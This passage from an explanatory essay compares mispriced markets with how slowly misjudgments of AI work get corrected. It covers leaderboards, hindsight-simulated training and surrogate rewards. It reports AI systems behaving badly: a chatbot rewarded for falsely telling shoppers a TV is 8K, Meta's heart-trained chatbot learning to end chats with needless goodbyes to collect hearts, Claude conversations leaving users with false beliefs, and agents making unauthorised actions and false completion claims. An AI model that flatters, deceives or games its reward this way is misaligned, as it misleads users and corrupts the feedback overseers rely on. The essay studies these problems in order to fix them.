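| Weather | 1.37 | 1.20 | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Sports prices were nearly calibrated a week before settlement. Political prices were still too cautious in the last hour, and weather prices went from too cautious to too extreme. Some of this variation is noise, since Le estimates that about half of the raw differences in b come from estimation error. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) found that, in the sports markets it covers, prices behaved like probabilities in the middle of a contract's life but not in its final minutes.

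In Kalshi's political markets, the prices of the largest trades were the furthest from calibrated. b was 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. The evidence for the same pattern on Polymarket is weak.

Calibration is also different from accuracy. About 38 per cent of the Kalshi contracts in Le's data paid out, so a price of 38 cents on every contract would have been well calibrated but given no information about which ones would pay out. Prices become more informative as an event approaches and news comes in. Le's results are about calibration, or whether people can take a price at face value, and that improves unevenly.

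### Errors made on purpose

Researchers who don't know a market's correct price can still study how long errors last by creating one themselves. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, did this in 817 markets on Manifold, a platform where traders at the time could give their winnings to charity but not keep them. They randomly assigned each market to receive a bet that raised its price by 5 percentage points, a bet that lowered it by 5 points, or no bet. Because the three groups were otherwise alike, any later difference between their average prices came from the bets.

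The difference was still visible after 60 days. Other traders reversed part of it, fairly quickly in the first week and then more slowly. They reversed more of it in markets with more traders, more activity or a matching question on another platform, where anybody could look up a second price. A follow-up in markets where traders could exchange their winnings for dollars gave broadly similar results.

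The way Manifold sets prices helps explain why traders left some of the error uncorrected. An automated dealer holds y shares that pay 1 if the event happens and n shares that pay 1 if it doesn't. It keeps y × n constant and sets the price of a "yes" share at n/(n + y). Suppose it holds 100 of each, so the price is 50 per cent. Moving the price to 55 per cent costs about 10.55. A trader who is sure that 50 per cent was right can push it back to 50 for 9.55 and receives 20.10 "no" shares, which are worth 10.05 on average. The expected profit is only 0.50, and half the time the trader loses the whole stake. Anyone who dislikes risk will bet less and correct only part of the error. Traders may also take the new price as a sign that somebody has better information, in which case they have no reason to push it back.

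An earlier experiment at racetracks gave a very different result. As Rasooly and Rozzi recount, the economist Colin Camerer placed random bets on horses for a study published in 1998, and the effect on the odds vanished within about 20 minutes. The races were about to start, and regular bettors probably agreed more closely on what the odds should be. But Camerer also cancelled the bets after about 12 minutes, which caused part of the correction.

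### Durations compared

The last column gives the feature that seems to best explain how long each wrong price lasted: a settlement date, the ability to bet against the price, or neither.

| Case | Size of the error | How long it lasted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer's racetrack bets | Not comparable | About 20 minutes, with the bets cancelled after 12 | Settlement date: the race was about to start |
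| Palm and 3Com | Rest of 3Com at minus $63 a share | 47 trading days until the contradiction ended | Ability to bet: few Palm shares to borrow. A date then helped end it |
| Taiwan Fund | Up to three times the value of its shares | Above one and a half times for 30 weeks | Ability to bet: Americans could not freely buy the shares |
| Kalshi contracts | 70 cents meant about 75 per cent | From over a month before settlement to the last hour, on average | Settlement date, though politics and weather stayed wrong |
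| Manifold experiment | 5 percentage points | Partly reversed, but still visible after 60 days | Neither: traders could bet, but had little to gain |
| Royal Dutch and Shell | 10 per cent on average | On and off for at least 22 years | Settlement date: none until the merger |
| Twelve pairs of twins | 10 per cent, falling to 5 | Four and a half months on average, about five years at most | Settlement date: none until a merger |
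| Value shares | About 37 per cent too cheap | About half of the wedge left after six years | Settlement date: none. Possibly a reward for risk |
| Commodities, bonds, indices and currencies | Prices wrong by a factor of about 1.5 | Growth for up to two years, then reversal over many years | Neither: traders could bet, but nobody knew the true value |

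## What decides how soon a judgment of AI work is corrected?

People correct a mistaken judgment of AI work only when evidence of how the work turned out reaches those who rate it or train models on the ratings. This can take less than a day for a mathematical counterexample, but for a business strategy it may take years or never happen, because nobody can see what a different strategy would have achieved. Collecting more ratings in the meantime helps less than one might expect.

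### How far the comparison with markets goes

Most of what explains a wrong price has a rough counterpart in the rating of AI work.

| Market | AI work |
|---|---|
| Price | Average approval |
| Fundamental value | Quality that outcomes later reveal |
| Noise traders, who trade on sentiment | Casual raters, who go by how an answer looks |
| Arbitrageurs, who know the value | Expert checkers, who can spot the flaw |
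| Arbitrageurs' capital | Experts' time |

The comparison with arbitrage is most useful for understanding the limits on experts' time. Experts can run out of time just when models produce more than anybody can read, much as arbitrageurs can run out of money just when prices are furthest from value. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a large team of physicists rechecked how six physics tests had marked AI answers. They got through only 56 of the 70 problems in one test because they lacked people with the right expertise.

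In other ways, rating AI work is unlike trading. A noise trader who overpays usually loses money and then has less to trade with, but a rater who gives five stars to a false answer loses nothing, and their next rating counts just as much.

Few people earn a living by disputing overrated answers, and an expert who disputes one usually gets a single vote, like everybody else. If 99 people give an answer four stars and one expert gives it one star, the average is still 3.97. In a market, an arbitrageur can bet more when the price is further from the true value.

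A popular share changes hands thousands of times a day, and each trade is a new chance to correct the price. Most AI outputs get one rating or none. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) points out that people judge each prompt only once on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The average over many different answers can improve, but nobody revisits the original verdict.

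Models also adapt to their raters, whereas a share's future payments do not change just because investors misjudge them. Training pushes a model towards whatever its raters overlook, and developers can get a similar effect by choosing among finished models. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, who found that some companies had privately tested many variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best performer. The variant chosen this way is likely to be one that voters overrate.

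For these reasons, the market evidence is more useful for identifying what has to happen before an error can be corrected than for estimating how long correction will take for AI. The Palm contradiction lasted nine weeks, and value shares took six years to make up half the difference, but those durations depended on borrowing fees, nervous clients and merger dates.

### Five things that have to happen

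For an outcome to correct a judgment of AI work:

1. An outcome has to occur.
2. Somebody has to see it.
3. Somebody has to trace it to the AI's output.
4. The news has to reach the people who rate the output or train the model.
5. It has to arrive in time to matter.

Often the work has no outcome because people rejected it. A court that refuses bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, because outcomes exist only for the selected cases.

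The same thing happens with code. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) studied 37,623 changes that five AI coding agents and human programmers proposed to open-source projects, and followed the merged ones for 90 days. Kraishan reports that projects merged 83 per cent of the changes from OpenAI's Codex, 76 per cent of the human ones and 43 per cent of those from GitHub Copilot. They later undid 12.5 per cent of Copilot's merged changes and 11.5 per cent of the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This doesn't show that Copilot wrote code as good as people's, because more than half of its changes were never merged and nobody knows how those would have fared.

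Even when work goes ahead, the person who relied on it may be unable to tell whether it was good. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, described what economists now call *credence goods*, whose quality buyers cannot judge even after use. One of their examples is an appendix removal. The patient feels the same afterwards whether or not the appendix was diseased, so recovering well is no evidence that the operation was necessary. Much AI advice is like this. If an AI tells someone that a contract is safe to sign and no dispute arises, that person will never learn whether the AI was right. Similarly, Claude's users kept approving of conversations that had left them with false beliefs, presumably because nothing had exposed the mistake.

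People may see a bad result clearly and still not connect it with the AI. A shop that follows an AI's plan and loses money could blame the plan, the economy or its own staff. The programmers in METR's first trial could not see that AI had slowed them down, because they never did the same task both with and without it.

The result then has to reach whoever is judging the work. For privacy reasons, Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they learned how Claude's advice turned out only if the user came back to the same conversation and said so.

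Finally, people may learn of a mistake too late to correct it. A patient cannot undo an operation after learning that it was unnecessary, for example. But a developer who learns of a flaw after replacing a model can still use that knowledge to train the next one, if it is similar enough to have the same flaw.

### What remains hidden

Waiting longer exposes more flaws, but it does nothing about those that cannot be exposed at all. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 30 per cent of the flaws in an AI's work can never come to light and that each of the others has a 10 per cent chance of doing so every month. After t months the proportion still hidden is

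0.3 + 0.7 × 0.9^t.

| Months | Flaws still hidden | Proportion of these that can never come to light |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30% |
| 6 | 67% | 45% |
| 12 | 50% | 60% |
| 24 | 36% | 84% |
| 60 | 30% | Nearly all |

About half of the flaws are still hidden after a year, and 30 per cent are still hidden after five years. Of every 100 original flaws, 7 are found in the first month and only 2 in the thirteenth. A developer could easily take this decline as a sign that the work is now sound.

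Nobody knows the real percentages, and they surely differ from one kind of work to another. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked 464,900 code-quality problems that AI tools had introduced into software projects and found that 22.7 per cent were still there, including some more than nine months old. We can't infer from this how many are permanent, because many were recent. The number of surviving problems had grown from a few hundred to over 100,000 in about a year. Programmers may also have noticed some of the problems and decided they weren't worth fixing.

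### From hours to years

Judgments of mathematical work can be corrected fastest, because people can write a proof in a form that a computer checks line by line. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra, that came out of work by Anthropic's model Claude Fable. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof dated the same day. Such a check settles only the exact statement entered, so people still have to confirm that it is the one they meant.

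A counterexample can be easy to check even without a computer. The conjecture concerns maps built from polynomials. Each has a Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if that determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then the map has an inverse, so two different inputs can never give the same output. The counterexample is

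F(x, y, z) = ((1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm that both points go to the same place. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), for example, 1 + xy is −1/2, so the first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4.

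The mathematician Terence Tao calls this "an extremely quick verification" in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. He also explains why brute force would be very unlikely to find such a map. The determinant of a map this size could have 1,329 nonconstant terms, and all of them have to cancel. The difficulty of finding an answer is therefore a poor guide to how long people will need to check it.

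Judgments of code take longer to correct, because the tests that run in minutes cover only part of what makes code good. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark, counts an AI's solution to a real software problem as correct if it passes the project's tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions. METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on the agents' ability, because the agents, which dated from 2024 and 2025, could not revise their work after feedback as a human programmer would.

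Some faults appear only when someone builds on the code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed working functions from real projects, had AI agents write them again, and kept only the versions that passed the existing tests. The same agent then attempted a further task twice, once building on the AI's version and once on the original human one. It usually did worse on the AI's version. The largest drop was for the model GLM 4.7 on a set of professional projects, from a success rate of 45.2 per cent on human code to 32.0 per cent on AI code. When only one of the two attempts succeeded, it was the one on human code 64 per cent of the time.

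Standard measures of code complexity mostly did not explain the difference. The clearest signs of trouble were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors, which a reviewer could easily miss. An ordinary team has only one version of its code, so if the later task failed, the team might well blame whoever attempted it.

Kraishan's results are more favourable to the agents. Within 90 days, none of the five agents had created more follow-up work per changed line than people had, and projects undid only 6.1 per cent of Codex's merged changes. They undid 14.5 per cent of Devin's, a higher share than of people's. But agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, and Kraishan identified undone changes from programmers' messages, which misses rewrites that the messages don't mention. Patel and colleagues' comparison is better controlled, but it tested how well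 an AI, not a person, could build on the code. Both studies examined agents from 2025.

Medical advice can take months to show its effects, and the patient may misread them. In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, which is toxic, and used it for three months. He then went to hospital because he thought his neighbour was poisoning him. The doctors traced his illness to the bromide, but they never saw the conversation, so they could not tell exactly what ChatGPT had advised. A single case cannot show how often this happens. Still, Sharma and colleagues found that the risk of Claude distorting users' beliefs, values or actions was concentrated in subjects such as relationships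 and health, where results tend to come late and in private.

Judgments about strategy take the longest to correct. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024), Otis and colleagues gave some of 640 small-business owners in Kenya an AI mentor and the others an ordinary business guide. Over five months the AI made no difference on average. It seems to have improved results by about 15 per cent for owners whose businesses had been doing well and worsened them by about 8 per cent for those who had been struggling. An owner who lost money could not have known whether the advice was to blame, because only comparing the two groups revealed its effect. Five months is also a short time in which to judge a strategy. ChatGPT is only four years old, so no ten-year plan written with it has reached its end.

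### Correct work that people mark wrong

People can also underrate AI work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, with answers from the experts who supplied them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. Chandra and colleagues took these problems back to the experts, who found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's. Astra's final score was 49 out of 50.

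Ansari and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale. They examined 152 apparent AI failures on three sets of physics questions from public sources. The AI was wrong in only four. In the rest, the question, the official answer or the marking was at fault. One question asked for the tension in a rope around three balls, each of weight P. The AI answered P/(3√6), which equals the official answer, √6P/18, but the automatic marker gave it zero. That question belongs to PHYBench, which had been public since April 2025, so its marker may have been rejecting correct answers for 17 months when the audit came out.

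The corrections raised scores considerably. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard problems from experts, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47 to 79 per cent. Ansari and colleagues left out 86 of the original 202 questions, which may account for some of that rise. The audit also focused mainly on unfair failures. For four of the six tests, it covered only questions the model had failed every time, so it would have missed wrong answers the marker had accepted.

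Automated tests of code can be unfair in a similar way. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers usually write a test to confirm one particular change, so the test may reject a different solution that works just as well.

It may often be easier to correct people who overrate AI work than people who underrate it, whereas in share markets informed traders find it harder to correct a price that is too high than one that is too low. People use the work they overrate and eventually see some of it fail, but they discard the work they underrate, so they get no evidence that they were wrong. The physics answers were an exception because experts looked again at what they had rejected, which few people do with a chatbot's answer they dislike.

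### Do more votes make a leaderboard more accurate?

Public leaderboards collect far more votes than any laboratory study, but their rankings still differ from measured ability in ways that more votes would probably not fix. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) ranked 116 models using about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works like Chatbot Arena. For the 38 models that also appear in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.72, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

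That is fairly good agreement. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so the votes agree with measured ability about as well as benchmarks agree with one another. The two figures cover different sets of models, so they are only roughly comparable.

Chance probably explains little of the remaining disagreement. The average model on Compar:IA took part in about 2,400 comparisons, so its win rate is uncertain by only about one percentage point. More votes would mainly help separate models that are almost equal.

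Voters' preference for neat formatting does not seem to explain it either. Between otherwise comparable answers, the one with noticeably more bold text had about 19 per cent higher odds of winning. But when Zilinskas and colleagues removed the estimated effect of formatting, the correlation with Epoch's index fell from 0.72 to 0.70, and none of the correlations with six other benchmarks clearly improved. Better models may also format their answers better, in which case the adjustment removes some real information about quality.

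The top places in a ranking can be fragile even with very many votes. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025), removing the right 0.003 per cent of votes, or 30 in a million, can change the top of a ranking.

Other errors stay the same size however many votes arrive. Arena gives each model a single score and uses the scores to predict how often one model should beat another. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* shows that these predictions are less accurate for closely related models, such as two versions of the same model. In its simulations, about 260 direct votes between two related models were enough to estimate their win rate to within 3 percentage points. Votes against other opponents left the estimate off by 2.5 points, no matter how many there were. The effect on the overall ranking is small because most votes are between unrelated models.

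A stable leaderboard can also hide a lot of disagreement about individual answers. *Whose Gold?* (2026) used comparisons judged by both crowdworkers and screened experts. Switching from one group's labels to the other's reversed the verdict on 29.8 per cent of items, but the ranking of six models did not change. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86 per cent of the time. The reversals are a bigger concern for developers than the ranking, because a reward model is trained on verdicts about individual answers.

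Voters also become harder to please over time, so votes from different years are not equivalent. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 for models that did not change in that time. Voters could choose either answer, call a tie or say that both were bad, and they did not know which models they were judging until after they had voted. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that people had judged often in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent on average.

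The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote, probably because better models had raised everybody's expectations. Harder questions do not seem to explain the rise, which was nearly as large after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts. Approval of these models therefore fell without any new evidence from outcomes, so a fall in approval does not by itself show that people have discovered the truth. Some voters may have learned to notice real flaws, however, and researchers cannot use the votes to separate that effect from higher expectations.

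In 2024 the stronger model in each pair consistently won about two thirds of the votes for one answer or the other. That share should have risen if voters had become better at telling good answers from bad ones. This doesn't directly test accuracy, because Chen and colleagues used the votes themselves to decide which model was stronger, but it does suggest that comparing two answers is steadier than judging one against a private standard. They also removed most of the drift in the "both are bad" votes afterwards by estimating it from other pairs of unchanged models and subtracting it, which cut the average rise from 1.4 points a month to 0.2.

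Arena no longer relies on votes alone. In October 2026, it added an index based on real sessions with AI agents, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Such failures can leave traces in the session record, where someone can find them even if the user never noticed.

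## Can training feedback wait for the outcome?

Training feedback can wait for the outcome if the outcome arrives within hours or days. If it takes months, developers can show raters a simulated outcome or train on an early measurement that tends to correlate with the eventual outcome, such as whether users come back. Both substitutes can mislead. Few developers have published attempts to train a language model on what actually happened to its users.

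### Rating a prediction or a result

When a shopper buys a television on a chatbot's advice and rates that advice before the television arrives, the rating depends on how the shopper expects the purchase to turn out. This is *foresight feedback*. *Hindsight feedback* is a rating given after seeing a real or simulated outcome. Liang and colleagues argue that foresight feedback rewards a chatbot for raising expectations, because the chatbot can change what the shopper expects but not how good the television is.

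They define a value for each kind of feedback. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as the television having an 8K picture. Let z be the shopper's state of mind after the conversation, which affects what the shopper does next, and let U(s, z) be how well things then go for the shopper on average. In simplified notation,

foresight value = Σ b(s | z) U(s, z)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) U(s, z),

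where both sums run over all possible states of the world. The two values differ only in their probabilities. b(s | z) is how likely the shopper thinks each state is after the conversation, and w(s) is how likely it is according to a simulator. The chatbot's words can change b, but they cannot change w if the simulator never receives them.

Suppose the television is really 4K. Buying an 8K set is worth 1 to the shopper, buying a 4K set is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. A shopper who hears a false promise of 8K is 90 per cent sure of getting it and buys, while one who hears the truth buys nothing.

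| What the chatbot tells the shopper | Foresight value | Hindsight value, accurate simulator | Hindsight value, simulator gives 8K a 20% chance | Hindsight value, simulator gives 8K a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It has 8K (false) | 0.8 | −1 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| It does not have 8K (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Foresight feedback favours the lie by 0.8. If the chatbot praises the product so heavily that the shopper becomes 99 per cent sure, the lie's value rises to 0.98. Hindsight feedback gives no extra reward for this praise, because the shopper was going to buy anyway. Hindsight feedback still favours the truth when the simulator wrongly gives 8K a 20 per cent chance, so a simulator can be fairly inaccurate and still help.

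The simulator cannot be too inaccurate, though. At 60 per cent accuracy, training rewards the lie again. A chatbot trained with an accurate enough simulator would gain nothing by exaggerating, but it would still gain by steering shoppers towards whatever the simulator overrates.

The argument also fails if the simulator is given the conversation and treats the chatbot's claims as true, since w then depends on the chatbot's words too. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. Even then, the rater sees the conversation as well as the outcome, and might give the chatbot some credit for being charming.

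### Training with simulated hindsight

The method is called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, or RLHS. In the shopping task it works like this:

1. The researchers choose a product, generate three options with different prices and features, and give a simulated customer one firm requirement, such as an 8K picture.
2. The customer, played by the language model Llama 3.1 70B, consults the chatbots of two shops.
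3. The customer decides in each shop whether to buy one of the options or nothing.
4. The simulator reveals the outcome, for example whether the item meets the requirement.
5. The customer chooses the shop that gave the better service.
6. The researchers train the chatbot on 10,000 such choices.

Ordinary training on immediate feedback leaves out the fourth step. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with immediate feedback and with simulated hindsight, using a reward model and reinforcement learning in both cases. On their scale from −1 to 1, immediate feedback produced an average rating of 0.97 and an average decision quality of −0.71. With simulated hindsight, the rating was lower, at 0.41, but decision quality was higher, at 0.18.

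They then replaced the 70B simulator with the small model they were training. It simulated outcomes less accurately, but decision quality reached 0.12. This supports the claim that a simulator can help without being very accurate, at least in a shop where a table of features determines the outcome.

### The shopping study

Liang and colleagues compared two chatbots in a study of 200 human shoppers, using a slightly newer model, Llama 3 8B, as the base for each. Half of the shoppers used the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, whose results appeared earlier, and half used one trained with hindsight.

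| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Decision quality (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The regret rate comes from asking buyers whether they would keep or return the item. Decision quality is measured as before. It is 0 if the buyer purchases nothing, −1 if the item is unsuitable, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable item divided by the price paid (for example, 600/800 = 0.75).

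The two chatbots' immediate ratings differ by only 0.05, well within chance for groups of this size. A developer comparing the chatbots by satisfaction at the end of the chat would have had no basis for choosing between them. Higher immediate ratings were associated with better decisions for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but Liang and colleagues found no significant relationship for the other.

Hindsight removes only the errors that the outcome exposes. In one simulated case, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two machines had them, at $950 and $770, but the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it, for a decision quality of 770/950 = 0.81. Learning that its racks did adjust would not have revealed the cheaper machine. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals information about all the options, which should catch this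 kind of error, but real buyers seldom get that much information. Participants who bought nothing received no new information, so the study could not measure regret over good products that a chatbot had talked them out of buying.

The evidence has other limits. Liang and colleagues published the final version in July 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024 and are very small by current standards. The study's participants saw only ten shopping scenarios. Training used simulated raters, although in a separate check their choice of shop matched that of the majority of 30 people in all ten scenarios tested.

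The task is also unusually easy to simulate, because a customer has one clear requirement and the item either meets it or does not. For a business plan or a medical treatment, the simulator has to predict what will happen, and it may make the same mistakes as the chatbot. If both models learned from the same texts that a useless remedy works, the simulator will simulate satisfied patients, and training will reinforce the bad advice.

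Simulated people can also respond too weakly. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (Persson, 2026) compared simulated and human responses using an archive of experiments from the website Upworthy. Before adjustment, the simulated responses showed only 39 per cent of the effect seen in people. Adjusting them with human data closed the gap, so developers who simulate outcomes probably still need to collect some real outcomes.

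### What waiting costs

Training on real outcomes avoids the simulator's errors, but most users never report them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) note in *Position* that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed someone's behaviour or helped with their problem, because finding out requires following up with them. A survey a year later will usually produce far fewer labels than a button under each answer.

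Each late label is also less informative about the answer, because many other things affect the result in the meantime. Suppose a better answer raises immediate approval from 50 to 55 per cent. A developer comparing two versions of a chatbot would need about 1,600 users of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the same answer raises the share of users whose businesses survive the year from 50 to 50.1 per cent, the developer would need about 4 million users of each.

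In a simulation, researchers can remove much of this noise by rerunning the same period, which they can't do with a real shop. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) trains a model to run simulated businesses. It restores a business to the same morning four times, with the same history and the same future random events, and lets the model make different decisions each time. Any difference in profit then comes from those decisions.

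While the developer waits, users also learn what a model is good at and change their requests, so last year's results may concern questions that people no longer ask. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that this adaptation can also distort the results, because a user's next prompt depends on the model's previous answers. A model could improve its average score by discouraging users from asking difficult questions, without answering any question better.

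Meanwhile, developers replace the models. The software company Cursor updates its coding model from users' responses as often as every five hours (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). At that pace, if an outcome took a year to arrive, the version that produced the output would be about 1,750 updates old. Large general models change more slowly, but still much faster than once a year. Kirgis and colleagues' 2026 study of AI research included a run with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and by October Kanke was testing GPT-6 Astra.

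Old labels can still help if the new model has the same flaws. However, Jackson and colleagues try to use data only from the current version of the model, because older data make training harder and increase the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

How long a developer should wait depends on how much later consequences matter. Liang and colleagues assume that people discount the future, so a benefit t steps away counts for γ^t of its full value. If a rater sees N steps of the outcome, the unseen part can account for at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the total value that could be at stake. With monthly steps, a year of hindsight leaves at most 25 per cent unseen if γ = 0.9, but up to 88 per cent if γ = 0.99. A year is therefore plenty of time to judge a television but may be far too short to judge career advice.

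### How much delay slows learning

*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that delayed feedback does little harm if the world stays the same but can do a lot if it keeps changing. The paper studies a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and sees the results late. It measures the harm by the learner's *regret*, which here means how much less total reward the learner gets than the best single option would have given.

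In the easier setting, the result of each option varies by chance but its average never changes. An old result is then as useful as a new one. The learner's expected regret is at most

R₀ + Σ Δᵢ Gᵢ,

where R₀ is the expected regret without delay, Δᵢ is how much worse option i is than the best one on average, and Gᵢ is the expected peak number of results still outstanding for that option. Suppose a developer chooses one of two styles of advice every day, one style is better by 0.1 points on average, and every result takes a year. The delay then costs at most 0.1 × 365 = 36.5 points, whether the developer carries on for two years or for twenty. Over twenty years that is only 0.005 points a day.

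In the harder setting, results can change in any pattern, so a late result may no longer apply. Joulani and colleagues' method runs many copies of the learner and makes each wait for its own result before it chooses again. With 365 results outstanding there are 366 copies, and each learns from only a small part of the evidence. If f(n) is the greatest possible regret after n choices without delay, the limit with G results outstanding becomes

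(G + 1) f(n / (G + 1)).

For many learning methods, f grows with the square root of n. A year's delay on daily choices then multiplies the limit by √366, or about 19, so the learner needs 366 times as many choices to guarantee the same average regret per choice.

These are upper limits, and Joulani and colleagues had not ruled out a better method for when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. The easier setting also assumes that a result's delay is unrelated to how good the result is. That is doubtful for AI advice, since harm may take longer to show than benefit. Training a chatbot probably falls between the two settings, because some facts about good advice hardly change, while users and models change all the time.

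### Using an early measurement instead

A *surrogate* is an early measurement that developers or researchers use in place of a later outcome. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes the simplest kind as the short-run effect on some measure, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor.

The *surrogate index*, which Athey and colleagues developed, combines several early measurements into one prediction. Let M be the early measurements, X what the researcher knew about each person beforehand, and Y the late outcome. Using past data in which Y is already known, the researcher estimates

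index(M, X) = E[Y | M, X],

the average late outcome for people with those characteristics and early measurements. In a new experiment, the researcher measures M, calculates the index for each person and compares the groups' averages without waiting for Y.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for this to work. First, no hidden factor may affect both which version a person gets and how that person fares. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the early measurements must capture every way the new version affects the late outcome (*surrogacy*). Third, early measurements must predict late outcomes in the new experiment as they did in the past data (*comparability*).

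Suppose that in the past, 60 per cent of users who returned to a chatbot within a week said a year later that it had helped them, compared with 20 per cent of the others. A new version raises the proportion who return from 50 to 60 per cent, so the index predicts that the proportion who say it helped will rise from 40 to 44 per cent. But suppose the new version brings people back by leaving their questions half answered, and only 50 per cent of those who return later say it helped. The true figure falls to 38 per cent. Surrogacy fails because the new version affects the late outcome in a way that the return rate does not capture.

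A surrogate can also be misleading when it is averaged over different people. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a change that makes loyal subscribers use a service much more and wavering subscribers use it slightly less. Average use rises, but more people cancel. Statisticians call this the *surrogate paradox*.

Surrogates can nevertheless work well for choosing between a few versions. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared a surrogate index with actual customer revenue over 18 months. With only the first month of data, the index gave effect estimates indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. Targeting by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, so the index's prediction of long-term revenue mattered. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making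 Tool* (2023) examined 200 experiments at Netflix and concluded that running more and shorter tests was probably worth the loss in reliability.

A surrogate is more likely to fail in training than in an experiment. An experiment compares a few versions that people designed for reasons other than raising the surrogate score, whereas training searches for anything that raises it. The easiest way to raise the score may be behavior that was rare in the past data, and the surrogate's past relationship with the late outcome may not hold for that behavior.

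### What happened when Meta rewarded hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot on Love Reactions, the hearts that users can add to messages. They chose hearts partly because users who gave them at a higher rate on their first day were more likely to still be active one to two weeks later. A rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying. They considered retention itself harder to model because it is observed so late.

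Han and colleagues built the surrogate, a reward model that predicts hearts, and first tested it on ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. Its scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in the hearts users gave.

They then trained the chatbot on it, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. It also said "bye" in 2.8 per cent of its messages, up from 0.7 per cent, sometimes when the user had shown no sign of leaving. Users often give a heart to the last message of a pleasant chat, so the chatbot had learned to end chats. A version with a third of that weight on hearts received 9.7 per cent more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by only 4 per cent.

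The live test measured hearts but not retention. About one message in a thousand gets a heart, so a 28 per cent rise means about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. If the earlier relationship between heart rate and retention had held exactly, and that heart rate was also measured per message, this rise would have increased the odds of a user staying by about 0.02 per cent. Needless goodbyes could easily cancel such a small gain by driving users away.

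### Language models trained on what people did later

The quickest real outcome is the user's next message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses replies such as a complaint that the model ignored an instruction. The model processes the conversation again with the reply included, and training discourages the words in its original answer that are now less likely. This feedback reflects whether the answer satisfied the user, which is different from whether it was right.

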